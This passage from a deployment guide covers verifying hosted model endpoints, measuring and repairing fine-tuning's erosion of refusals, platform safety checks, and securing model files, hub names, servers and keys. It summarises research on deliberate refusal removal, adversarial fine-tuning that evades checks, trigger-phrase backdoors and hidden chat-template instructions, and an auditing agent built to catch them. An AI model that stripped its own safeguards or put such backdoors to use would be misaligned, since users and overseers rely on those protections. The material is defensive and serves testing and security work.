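where S is the average similarity of pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both copies run the same model, answers from different copies are as alike as answers from one copy, and D is close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it. If the real D exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled values, the copies probably differ.

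In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test detected a typical change 77 per cent of the time, but it was weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together AI's passed them all. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since Liang co-founded Together.

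Newer tests have confirmed the pattern. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent (2026) found that all six third-party hosts of a DeepSeek model differed from DeepSeek's own API, while the official API showed no difference when compared with itself. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) made testing cheaper by asking models to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. Each model picks some options more often than others, and this pattern can be used to identify it. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

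| Test | What the tester needs | Requests to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | 200–250 per test, ten tests for a verdict |
| Wu and colleagues | Token probabilities from a trusted copy | 600 one-token answers and 20 long ones |
| Miao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | 250 |
| Chauvin and colleagues | The endpoint's own earlier answers | 15 per check, after a search for suitable prompts |

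A positive result shows a difference but not its cause. Miao and colleagues found that a changed system prompt or setting could produce a positive result even when the host was running the right model. The difference may also have little practical effect. Wu and colleagues found little link between how far a host's outputs differed from the official API's and its score on science questions. However, DigitalOcean, the host with the most erratic answers, did fail more often on long agent tasks. Its pass rate fell from 83 per cent on the tasks with the least exposure to the model to 14 per cent on those with the most. The link between erratic answers and failure is tentative, because DigitalOcean's gap to the comparison host did not widen steadily and the tests ran at different times.

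A dishonest host could recognise such test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. This risk matters most to someone buying access to a well-known model. A deployer who uploaded the weights is more likely to face a configuration mistake than a dishonest host, and can find the mistake more easily because they can run the trusted copy themselves.

### Why a safety result belongs to one copy

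A hosted model can keep the original's answer quality but lose some of its safeguards, so checking quality alone is not enough. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quality and safety across 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, answer quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the rate at which the model refused harmful requests fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights in GPTQ, a common 4-bit format, the quality score rose by 8 points and the refusal rate fell by 68 points.

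Seven of the 11 copies in GPTQ and AWQ, another 4-bit format, had this hidden loss. Copies in GGUF formats with five or more bits did not, and their refusal rates moved by less than three points. All the models had 7 billion weights or fewer, and other language models judged the answers, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain. These results are still a good reason to repeat the safety test, which takes little compute compared with the fine-tuning.

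Safety scores can change for reasons other than quantization. Durner found that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security evaluations sometimes differed by 10 points or more between Hugging Face's Transformers on one type of GPU and vLLM on another. A fault in the chat template could have a larger effect, because models learn to refuse within the chat format. A model that continues the user's text instead of answering it, as Kimi K2 did, may not refuse at all.

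### A procedure for comparing the endpoint

1. **Record the reference.** Keep the copy that passed the tests and note its weights, number format, engine version, chat template, sampling settings and length limits. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists these details for each of its own references, and is a useful model.
2. **Build a fixed prompt set.** About 1,000 prompts from the service's own task, with answers that a program can check, are a good start. Add conversations with earlier tool calls, inputs close to the maximum length, and about 200 harmful requests that the reference refuses.
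3. **Run the set through the reference twice.** The difference between the runs shows how much scores vary by chance.
4. **Compare prompt lengths.** Most APIs return the number of tokens in the prompt. If the same message takes 31 tokens on the reference and 28 on the endpoint, the templates probably differ. This takes one request.
5. **Run the set against the endpoint.** State the sampling settings in every request instead of relying on defaults. Compare accuracy, refusals, tool calls, average answer length and the share of answers that hit the length limit.

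The threshold depends on the number of prompts. If the reference gets 80 per cent right and each copy answers 1,000 prompts, the scores of two identical copies will differ by no more than about 3.5 points in 95 per cent of comparisons. With 200 prompts, the margin is almost 8 points. A deployer with 1,000 prompts could investigate any drop of more than 3.5 points, which would catch a true drop of 5 points about four times in five. For refusals, 200 prompts are enough to detect a drop of 12 points, about the smallest of the nine hidden losses Kadadekar found.

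Tool calls need two thresholds, one for when the model calls a tool and a much stricter one for the format of the calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* requires an F1 score of at least 73 per cent for how closely a host matches the official API on when to call a tool. F1 combines the share of the host's calls that the official API also made with the share of the official API's calls that the host reproduced. The repaired vLLM copy scored 84 per cent and would have passed, even though a quarter of its calls were invalid. If the reference makes no invalid calls, even a handful from the endpoint should be explained.

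The deployer should run the full set at launch and after every change to the engine, template, GPU type, number format or model version. At $0.20 per million tokens, running 1,000 prompts at 1,500 tokens each, including the answers, costs $0.30, though reasoning models will use far more tokens. Moonshot's complete check for Kimi takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is too slow to repeat after each small update. A cheap daily check with a few near-tied prompts can cover the time between full runs. On Foundry, the deployer should also pin the template's version so its settings can't change without a new test.

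## Testing whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards

The procedure in the previous section checks whether an endpoint matches the copy that the deployer tested, but both can be unsafe if fine-tuning has made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Base developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or for help with violence. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training, even when the material is harmless and unrelated. The person doing the fine-tuning may not notice, because the model can still do its new task well.

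### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models gave more harmful answers on average afterwards. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warned in a policy brief on the work that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Other researchers later saw the same effect after training on school maths problems. Several groups have also found that deliberately removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning is cheap.

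A model could start answering harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it has become more inclined to answer everything. To find out which, *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of Llama 3 8B, which are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The researchers recorded activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction along which a prompt's position indicates whether the model treats it as harmful. They computed a second direction from pairs of answers to the same harmful prompt, one complying and one refusing. In the middle layers the two directions are almost at right angles, so activations can shift along one with little change along the other.

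They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and gave it a different set of harmful prompts. Harmfulness scores barely changed, while compliance scores rose much more. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters. The fine-tuned model could therefore still tell the two apart, but it complied more often. A likely reason is that nearly every request in an ordinary training set comes with a helpful answer.

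These measurements come from one model, and the activations could have shifted without causing the change in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they scored each training example by how much it would push the model towards compliance and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest scores. The model then answered 2 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 37 per cent after training on 1,000 random examples and 13 per cent before fine-tuning.

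In an earlier experiment that fits this explanation, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). It stayed much safer than copies trained the same way on the original answers. The damage seems to come mainly from answers that differ from those the model would have given.

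Deployers can use such scores to clean their data, but this helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from each collection, then repeated the training without the riskiest 20 per cent. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After, all data | After, riskiest fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
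| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 26.8 |

After fine-tuning on the same Alpaca data, Llama 3.1 lost about 51 points and Llama 3 only 11, so a deployer can't predict the loss from the dataset alone. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues also report results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly, but two rows are identical to rows for Llama 3, probably because of a copying mistake.

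Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, studied the weights instead of the activations. They compared a model's weights with those of a copy trained on harmful data, and called the difference the danger direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured at each step how far its weights had moved in the danger direction. The weights moved quickly at first, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. A deployer who tests a checkpoint saved early in training may therefore get a reassuring result shortly before the safeguards fail.

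### An audit of public fine-tunes

The researchers in these experiments did the fine-tuning themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face. They used 15 public benchmarks that cover harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, harmless requests that sound risky, and general ability. They compared each fine-tune's scores, from 0 to 100, with those of the Instruct version from the same family, which its developer trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

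Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 4.9 points on safety, while four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss. Negative numbers in the table mean the model did worse than the Instruct version.

| Model | Purpose or training | Safety | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Plain version, before instruction training | −17.5 | +3.5 |
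| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained on content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling other programs | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Deliberate removal of refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling other programs | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | General instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 |
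| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Trained on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Enforcing rules on chatbots | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling other programs | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The 17.5-point loss is for the base Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, so fine-tuning did not cause the loss. Han and Takahashi counted this model among the eight. The other seven lost 3.1 points on average.

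Even that figure may be too high. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights in one middle layer were from the Instruct version's. Plain Llama, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct were all 18.3 per cent away, while the other five models were between 0.9 and 3.8 per cent away. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct were therefore probably fine-tuned from plain Llama, which had few refusals to lose. The other five lost an average of 0.9 points. The names of the two starting models differ by one word, so a deployer should check which one a fine-tune came from before looking for subtler causes.

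The Qwen family had large changes in both directions that the average doesn't show. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points on safety but became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. A deployer who tested only harmful prompts would have rated it the best of the four fine-tunes. On average, the four scored 20 points worse than the original on harmless requests.

Han and Takahashi picked models with informative documentation and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so the averages do not describe Hugging Face as a whole. The absolute scores also look odd, since the Llama Instruct model seemed to refuse 73 per cent of harmless requests and scored 16.9 out of 100 on general ability. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent. Every tested model also received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden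 some safety losses. That could explain why the model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points. In two further groups of four, derivatives of an 8-billion-weight Llama scored 1.4 points higher on safety than the original, and those of a 27-billion-weight Qwen scored 2.3 points lower.

While searching for test models, Han and Takahashi also collected 2,688 derivatives of four small base models and used a language model to check their model cards, the descriptions published with the weights. Only 147 cards, or 5 per cent, mentioned safety, and 362 named the training data. The real numbers may be slightly higher, because a keyword filter had already removed about half of the cards. A mention of safety is also weak evidence of safety, because the count includes a card that announces the removal of refusals, whereas the card for Aegis-SFT-DPO documents its content-safety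 training.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Han and Takahashi's main proposal is a patch that restores refusals without retraining. They compute a direction from the Instruct model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which takes one or two minutes on an older GPU. They store the direction as a very small adapter that strengthens the signal along it in each layer. The same adapter works on every fine-tune in the family.

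The patch raised the average safety score of the eight Llama derivatives by 8.5 points, putting it above the original Instruct model's. Their average score on harmless requests fell by 2.1 points, and general ability did not change. The 27-billion-weight Qwen models gained 5.6 points on safety but lost 7.6 on harmless requests and 2.5 on general ability. The patch also lowered the overall score of three of the eight Llama models. RESTA, an older method that adds a larger correction to the weights, raised the safety score by 5.9 points and slightly improved the score on harmless requests.

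These gains depend on the judges. When Han and Takahashi used only one of the three judges, the safety gain on the small models sometimes disappeared or became a loss. They also built the patch from the same benchmarks as the test, although with different prompts, and did not try attacks designed to get around it. A patched model is in effect a new model, so the deployer has to run the whole test again.

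### How much safety scores vary

If a deployer tests a fine-tuned model only once, the score could easily have been different. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, five times for each combination, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which made 150 checkpoints including those from copies trained on the model's own answers. They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and used a language model to judge whether each answer helped with the request.

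Fine-tuning on the original Dolly and Alpaca answers made both models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes answered 73 per cent of the harmful requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Scores also varied between repeated tests of the same weights, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

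Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but they link to repositories that hold the plain versions. The high rates may therefore partly reflect models that refused little even before fine-tuning. This possibility matters less for their finding about instability.

Counting refusals also gives little information about how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues scored the answers to hate-speech requests with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text sounds. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and some were very toxic. The Llama model also complied more often, but its answers were hardly more toxic than before. In one case it nominally complied with a hateful request, but its reply was essentially harmless.

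### An acceptance test

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* advises customers to set up tests before they invest in training. The same order suits a safety test, because a deployer who chooses the limits after seeing the results will be tempted to accept them. The test compares the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, using the same prompts, system prompt, engine, number format and temperature. If the base model has an Instruct version, the comparison should use that one, even if the fine-tuning started from the plain version. One possible design is:

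| Prompts | Number | Reason to reject the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in many categories | 440 | It complies clearly more often than the base model |
| The most dangerous requests for this service, such as overdose questions for a health assistant | 300 | Any harmful answer |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | 250 | It refuses at least 5 points more often |
| The service's own task | 1,000 | It does no better than the base model with a good prompt |

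The limits are judgement calls, and a children's service would need stricter ones than an internal coding tool. The last row matters because a fine-tune that brings no gain is not worth any loss of safety. The deployer should run the harmful requests both with and without the system prompt, because a prompt that asks for refusals can hide a loss of safety in the model itself.

A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 test prompts could still give them to about 3 per cent of such requests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent. At a 3 per cent failure rate, a service that received 1,000 such requests a month would give about 30 harmful answers. In general, after n independent tests without a failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

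| Prompts tested, no failures | True rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This limit applies only to requests like those in the test. People who want a harmful answer will rephrase the question until something works, so their success rate can be much higher.

Sampling several answers to each prompt helps reveal harmful answers that appear only some of the time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in ten, a single attempt has a 10 per cent chance of revealing this, five attempts have a 41 per cent chance and twenty have an 88 per cent chance. Repeating prompts doesn't replace adding new ones, however. Five answers to each of 100 prompts still cover only 100 prompts, so the deployer can't use n = 500 in the formula.

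When a deployer compares training recipes, for example with and without filtered data, a difference of a few points between two single runs may be luck. Each recipe therefore needs at least three runs with different random seeds, which is affordable with adapters. The final test has to cover the exact weights that will go into service, because another run of the same recipe can produce a less safe model. If the deployer picks the safest of five runs, that run's score probably overstates the model's safety, so the model needs a second test with new prompts.

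Because both models answer the same prompts, the deployer can compare them prompt by prompt and ignore the prompts on which they agree. Suppose the base model complies with 44 of the 440 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model with 64, having newly complied with 30 and newly refused 10. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of these 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in only about two in a thousand comparisons. Comparing only the totals, 10 and 14.5 per cent, would give much weaker evidence, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 25 comparisons.

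A language model can judge the fine-tuned model's answers first, but people should read every answer it marks as harmful and a sample of the others. Han and Takahashi found that their judges had counted some answers as harmful even though they began with a refusal, and others as refusals even though they began with instructions.

The test takes little computing time. Five samples of each prompt from both models come to about 20,000 answers, or 10 million tokens at 500 tokens each. An H100 can generate these in under 20 minutes at the speeds Verma measured for a small model. Reasoning models and the judge add to this time, but reading the answers will take longer than the computing.

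A deployer whose model fails the test can filter the training data, train for fewer steps, add examples of refusals or try a patch. Each of these changes the weights, so the deployer has to repeat the test. Filters on live traffic add protection, but a deployer who relies on them should still know how the model behaves without them.

### What the platforms check

Some platforms run their own safety test when a customer fine-tunes a model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and a message names the categories. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and measures how often it produces content in those categories. It then classifies the model as deployable or not deployable. The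 thresholds are fixed, regardless of the customer's own content-filter settings. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, and it keeps only the verdict.

The Microsoft page names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, but customers can now fine-tune more models. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also lists the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and, in private preview, GPT-5, as well as four open-weight models from Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. The guide mentions safety evaluations only for jobs that the customer pauses. Microsoft allows pausing for OpenAI's proprietary models, so the checks probably cover the newer ones too. Neither document states whether Microsoft tests the four open-weight models, so a deployer who fine-tunes one should assume that nobody has tested it. The checks are part of the training job, so they don't cover weights that a customer trained elsewhere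 and uploaded.

Even where the checks apply, passing them is only a minimum requirement. The four categories omit help with cyberattacks, one of Han and Takahashi's four test areas. The verdict doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold, how it compares with its base model or whether it refuses too much. Foundry customers can also have an OpenAI model deployed automatically once training succeeds, so Microsoft's check may be the only safety test before the model goes live.

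Screening can block openly harmful training sets, but it does little to stop ordinary data from weakening a model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, rated least risky. The model then answered 67 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 37 per cent after training on random examples. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern on Dolly. On Alpaca, however, training on the classifier's choices was safer than training on random examples, so its ratings are at best an unreliable guide to this kind of damage.

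### False alarms

Customers complain that the checks also block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that Microsoft had rejected a classifier's training data because of 70 violent examples, which the classifier needed. Ayala's organisation had permission to change its content filters, but this did not cover training. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) had a GPT-4o job rejected for violence and tried to clean the data with OpenAI's moderation tool at a very strict setting. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, Lin (2025) reported that Microsoft had flagged most images in a training file as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, although the same check had accepted Lin's older files a month earlier.

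OpenAI's customers report similar problems. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same data, seed and settings, and the model failed a safety test it had previously passed. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, customers complain that OpenAI rejected clean data as an "unsafe training file" without explaining why. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer's model finished training, but the safety test crashed three times with an internal error and OpenAI marked the whole job as failed.

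These complaints come from people who chose to post, and nobody outside the companies can check whether their data was harmless, so the complaints don't show how often false alarms happen. Still, we should expect some inconsistency when a platform applies a fixed threshold to a score that changes from run to run. A model whose true score is close to the threshold will pass or fail almost at random.

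A deployer should leave time before a launch to deal with a failed check, and should keep the last version that passed. For OpenAI's customers, a failed check could prevent the launch altogether, because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

An attacker can build a training set of harmless-looking examples, and the fine-tuned model may behave normally on standard tests. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested whether an AI agent could find such models before they were deployed. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and adapt those requests to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

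Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's API to create eight malicious models, each based on a different published attack, and five harmless ones. All of them had passed the existing checks. An auditing agent then examined each model 20 times. With all its tools and a cut-off score of 9, it flagged the malicious models in 56.2 per cent of audits and the harmless ones in 1 per cent. It caught each attack at least once, but some much more often than others.

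The 1 per cent false-alarm rate rests on little evidence. It reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless models, and is compatible with a true rate of almost 5 per cent. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate fell to 6.2 per cent.

Some harmless models scored high because their safeguards really had weakened. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. The agent also found weakened safeguards in models trained on ordinary data, the accidental damage described above. Counting these high scores as errors makes sense if the goal is to catch attackers, but a deployer would want to know about the weakened safeguards.

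Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate would be a problem on a large platform. If 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch 56 and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged job in 19 would be a real attack. Flagged jobs would need a human review or a second audit. Egler and colleagues tried a version of the second option, in which another agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving the final score. Using only the training data and the ability to question both models, this method caught 49 per cent of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 6 per cent for a single agent with the same tools. Both results date from 2025, and an agent built on a current model would probably do better.

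The training data was the agent's most useful source. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the agent caught 23 per cent of attacks from the data alone, 19 per cent from the standard benchmark alone and 1 per cent by only questioning the models. A platform that runs the training job has the data, but someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from Hugging Face usually does not. In Han and Takahashi's census, only about one model card in seven named the dataset. Without the data, the acceptance test can measure ordinary loss of refusals but will probably miss a hidden change that someone made on purpose. Fine-tuning a well-known base model on data that the deployer has seen is safer.

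## Securing model files, keys and endpoints

Someone can replace a model's files between testing and launch, so the deployer releases a model they never tested. Once the endpoint is open, strangers may also run up its bill or use it to reach other systems. In the known cases, attackers and researchers rarely needed new techniques and mostly relied on an old file format, abandoned account names, servers that required no login, and keys left in public.

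### Files that can run code

Many older models and adapters use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file can include instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python runs as it opens the file. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, explains that someone who alters the file can add other instructions, which run before the loading program has checked anything.

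The safetensors format stores only tables of numbers, not Python objects, so the file contains no code to run. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* strongly recommends safetensors for weights that customers import into Bedrock. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the deployer can convert it once, on a machine with no keys, private data or internet connection, and upload only the converted copy.

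Safetensors protects only against code in the weights file. A model's repository can also contain Python code, which some loading tools run if the deployer allows it. The repository usually contains the chat template too, and a changed template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation while the weights stay the same. Someone could also have trained the weights to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, which no file format can prevent.

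A deployer can detect later changes to the tested files by recording a hash of each one, including the template and the settings. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different one. The launch script can recompute the hashes on the host and stop if any differ. Matching hashes show that the files are the ones the deployer tested, but not that they were clean to begin with.

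Platforms scan some models for the deployer. Microsoft checks the most prominent models in its catalogue for malware, known security holes, hidden code or network calls, and altered layers, and marks the scanned ones on their model cards. For DeepSeek R1, it also had experts examine the code and attack the model. Hugging Face searches for hidden code in models bound for the Foundry catalogue. Most of these checks look for malicious software, so a model trained to change its behaviour when given a trigger phrase could pass them. Microsoft warns that no scan detects everything. Deployers who upload their own weights should run their own scanner, because the catalogue checks don't cover those files.

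### Reused names on model hubs

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner and name, as in `zai-org/GLM-5.2-FP8`. When an owner deletes their account, the owner name becomes available again. A stranger can register it and upload a different model under the old address.

In 2025, Unit 42 showed that attackers could target customers of large clouds by registering the names of deleted model owners' accounts. Its researchers searched the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each platform, they registered one abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers, and deployed it from the catalogue. On Vertex AI, the code gave them access to a container with limited reach. On Foundry, it gave them the endpoint's permissions, and so initial access to the customer's Azure environment.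 They removed the code after the tests.

The risk is harder to notice when an owner transfers a model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so they keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and those requests fetch the stranger's model. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim. Google has scanned its catalogue daily since Unit 42's report and blocks the deployment of models whose owners' accounts no longer exist.

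The best defence is to specify the model's exact version as well as its name. Each version of a repository has a commit hash that depends on its contents, and Python's loading functions accept this hash as the `revision` setting. Hugging Face endpoints have an optional field for it in their advanced settings. Someone who takes over the name can't recreate the old version, so loading fails instead of starting the wrong model. The Modal command in the first section gives only a name, which is convenient for a trial but leaves the deployer dependent on whoever owns that name.

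For a production service, Unit 42 recommends copying the checked model to the deployer's own storage. The copy also protects the service if the model's owner deletes the original. A search for old model names in the deployer's code should cover default settings, comments and example scripts, where they tend to remain.

### Who can call the endpoint

Hugging Face endpoints are private by default, so only the deployer and members of the deployer's organisation can use them. They identify themselves with a personal access token. The endpoint is still reachable from the internet over an encrypted connection, so a stranger with a leaked token may be able to use it. If the endpoint runs on AWS, the deployer can use PrivateLink to limit access to one private network.

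The "authenticated" setting is less strict than it sounds because it admits anyone with a Hugging Face account, and the deployer pays for the GPU time that these strangers use. This setting and the public one can make sense for a demonstration with a low maximum number of replicas. The same form has two lists for settings passed to the container, and passwords and keys belong in the one marked secret.

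A deployer who rents a bare GPU has no such form. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine, accepts requests only from that machine by default. Its documentation tells users who want to share it with colleagues to change one setting, after which it accepts requests without a login from any address that can reach the machine. Ray, which spreads work over many machines, has a control panel with no login by design, on the assumption that a firewall protects it. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue in *InferD* that these design choices make open servers a predictable result of the software rather than simple carelessness.

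### How many servers are open

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, for 15 programs for running or building on language models. In April 2025 they found 320,102 services, including 155,423 Ollama servers. They then sent requests without a login to a sample of each type. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 responded to at least one kind of request and 220 responded at their text-generation endpoints. If the sample is representative, strangers could have generated text for free on about 89,000 Ollama servers. Only 10 of 362 vLLM servers responded.

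The overall total is less reliable. One domain accounted for 6,206 services at just two addresses, so there must be fewer separate operators than services.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a joint project with the scanning company Censys that counted 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. More than half were on fixed-line telecom networks, where home IP addresses often change, so some machines were probably counted several times. Nearly half of the servers advertised tool-calling, the ability to operate other programs. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, but the label only shows that a model can use tools, not that anyone has connected any.

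Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found servers by searching public web certificate logs for names that begin with "ai" or "llm". Marr's team sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, and 31 per cent answered. Some replies suggested that the servers handled medical questions or managed cloud systems. Other servers passed requests on to paid commercial models, so a stranger could run up a bill with a second company.

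The counts depend so much on the method that they are poor evidence of a trend. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated an earlier search on Shodan, another such search engine. The count rose from 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 to over 25,000 in April 2026, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising them. Still, all the larger surveys indicate at least tens of thousands of open servers.

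Strangers find a new server quickly. When Hammouchi and Lenzini set up a decoy that imitated Ollama, vLLM and other services but never ran a model, the first probes arrived within hours. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, the decoy received 24,192 requests from 2,342 IP addresses. Most of the addresses sent only one request, and many belonged to companies that scan the whole internet.

Three addresses made a more serious attempt, sending 601 requests to the imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers. LiteLLM can test a connection by starting a program named in the request, and the attackers tried to use this feature to start a program that steals credentials. It would have searched for about 80 kinds, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS, and then used the server's own cloud identity to open password stores. It would have returned the results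 inside the normal reply, so a firewall that watches for suspicious outgoing connections wouldn't have detected the theft. A second version, with added support for Azure and Kubernetes, arrived three days after the first. These attempts came from three addresses and targeted one decoy, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

To close a self-hosted server, the deployer should:

1. Set the engine to accept requests only from its own machine, and close its port in the firewall.
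2. Put a small web server in front of it that encrypts traffic, checks a token and limits requests per user.
3. Let that web server pass on only the addresses the application needs. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 28 per cent of Ollama servers also responded at the address for deleting models.
4. Give the machine's cloud identity permission to read the model files and little else, so that a break-in reveals few other secrets.
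5. Send a request without a token from a phone or another outside network, and check that it fails.

### Stolen keys

A thief with a valid key can use a paid model without finding an open server. Security companies call the theft of paid model access "LLMjacking". *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some whose total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access (David, 2026, *LLMjacking*). Criminals also resell stolen access. One service offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

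The possible loss from a leaked key depends on what the key can do. If it only works on a dedicated endpoint, the maximum number of replicas limits the bill. A key that can call any pay-per-token model in a cloud account may have no such limit, so the deployer of a small fine-tuned model can lose far more through an account-wide key than through one restricted to the model's endpoint.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs an attack from November 2025. The attacker found AWS keys in public storage that also held documents for an AI application. The keys belonged to an account that could edit small programs in the victim's cloud, one of which ran with administrator rights. The attacker obtained administrator keys within eight minutes by changing that program.

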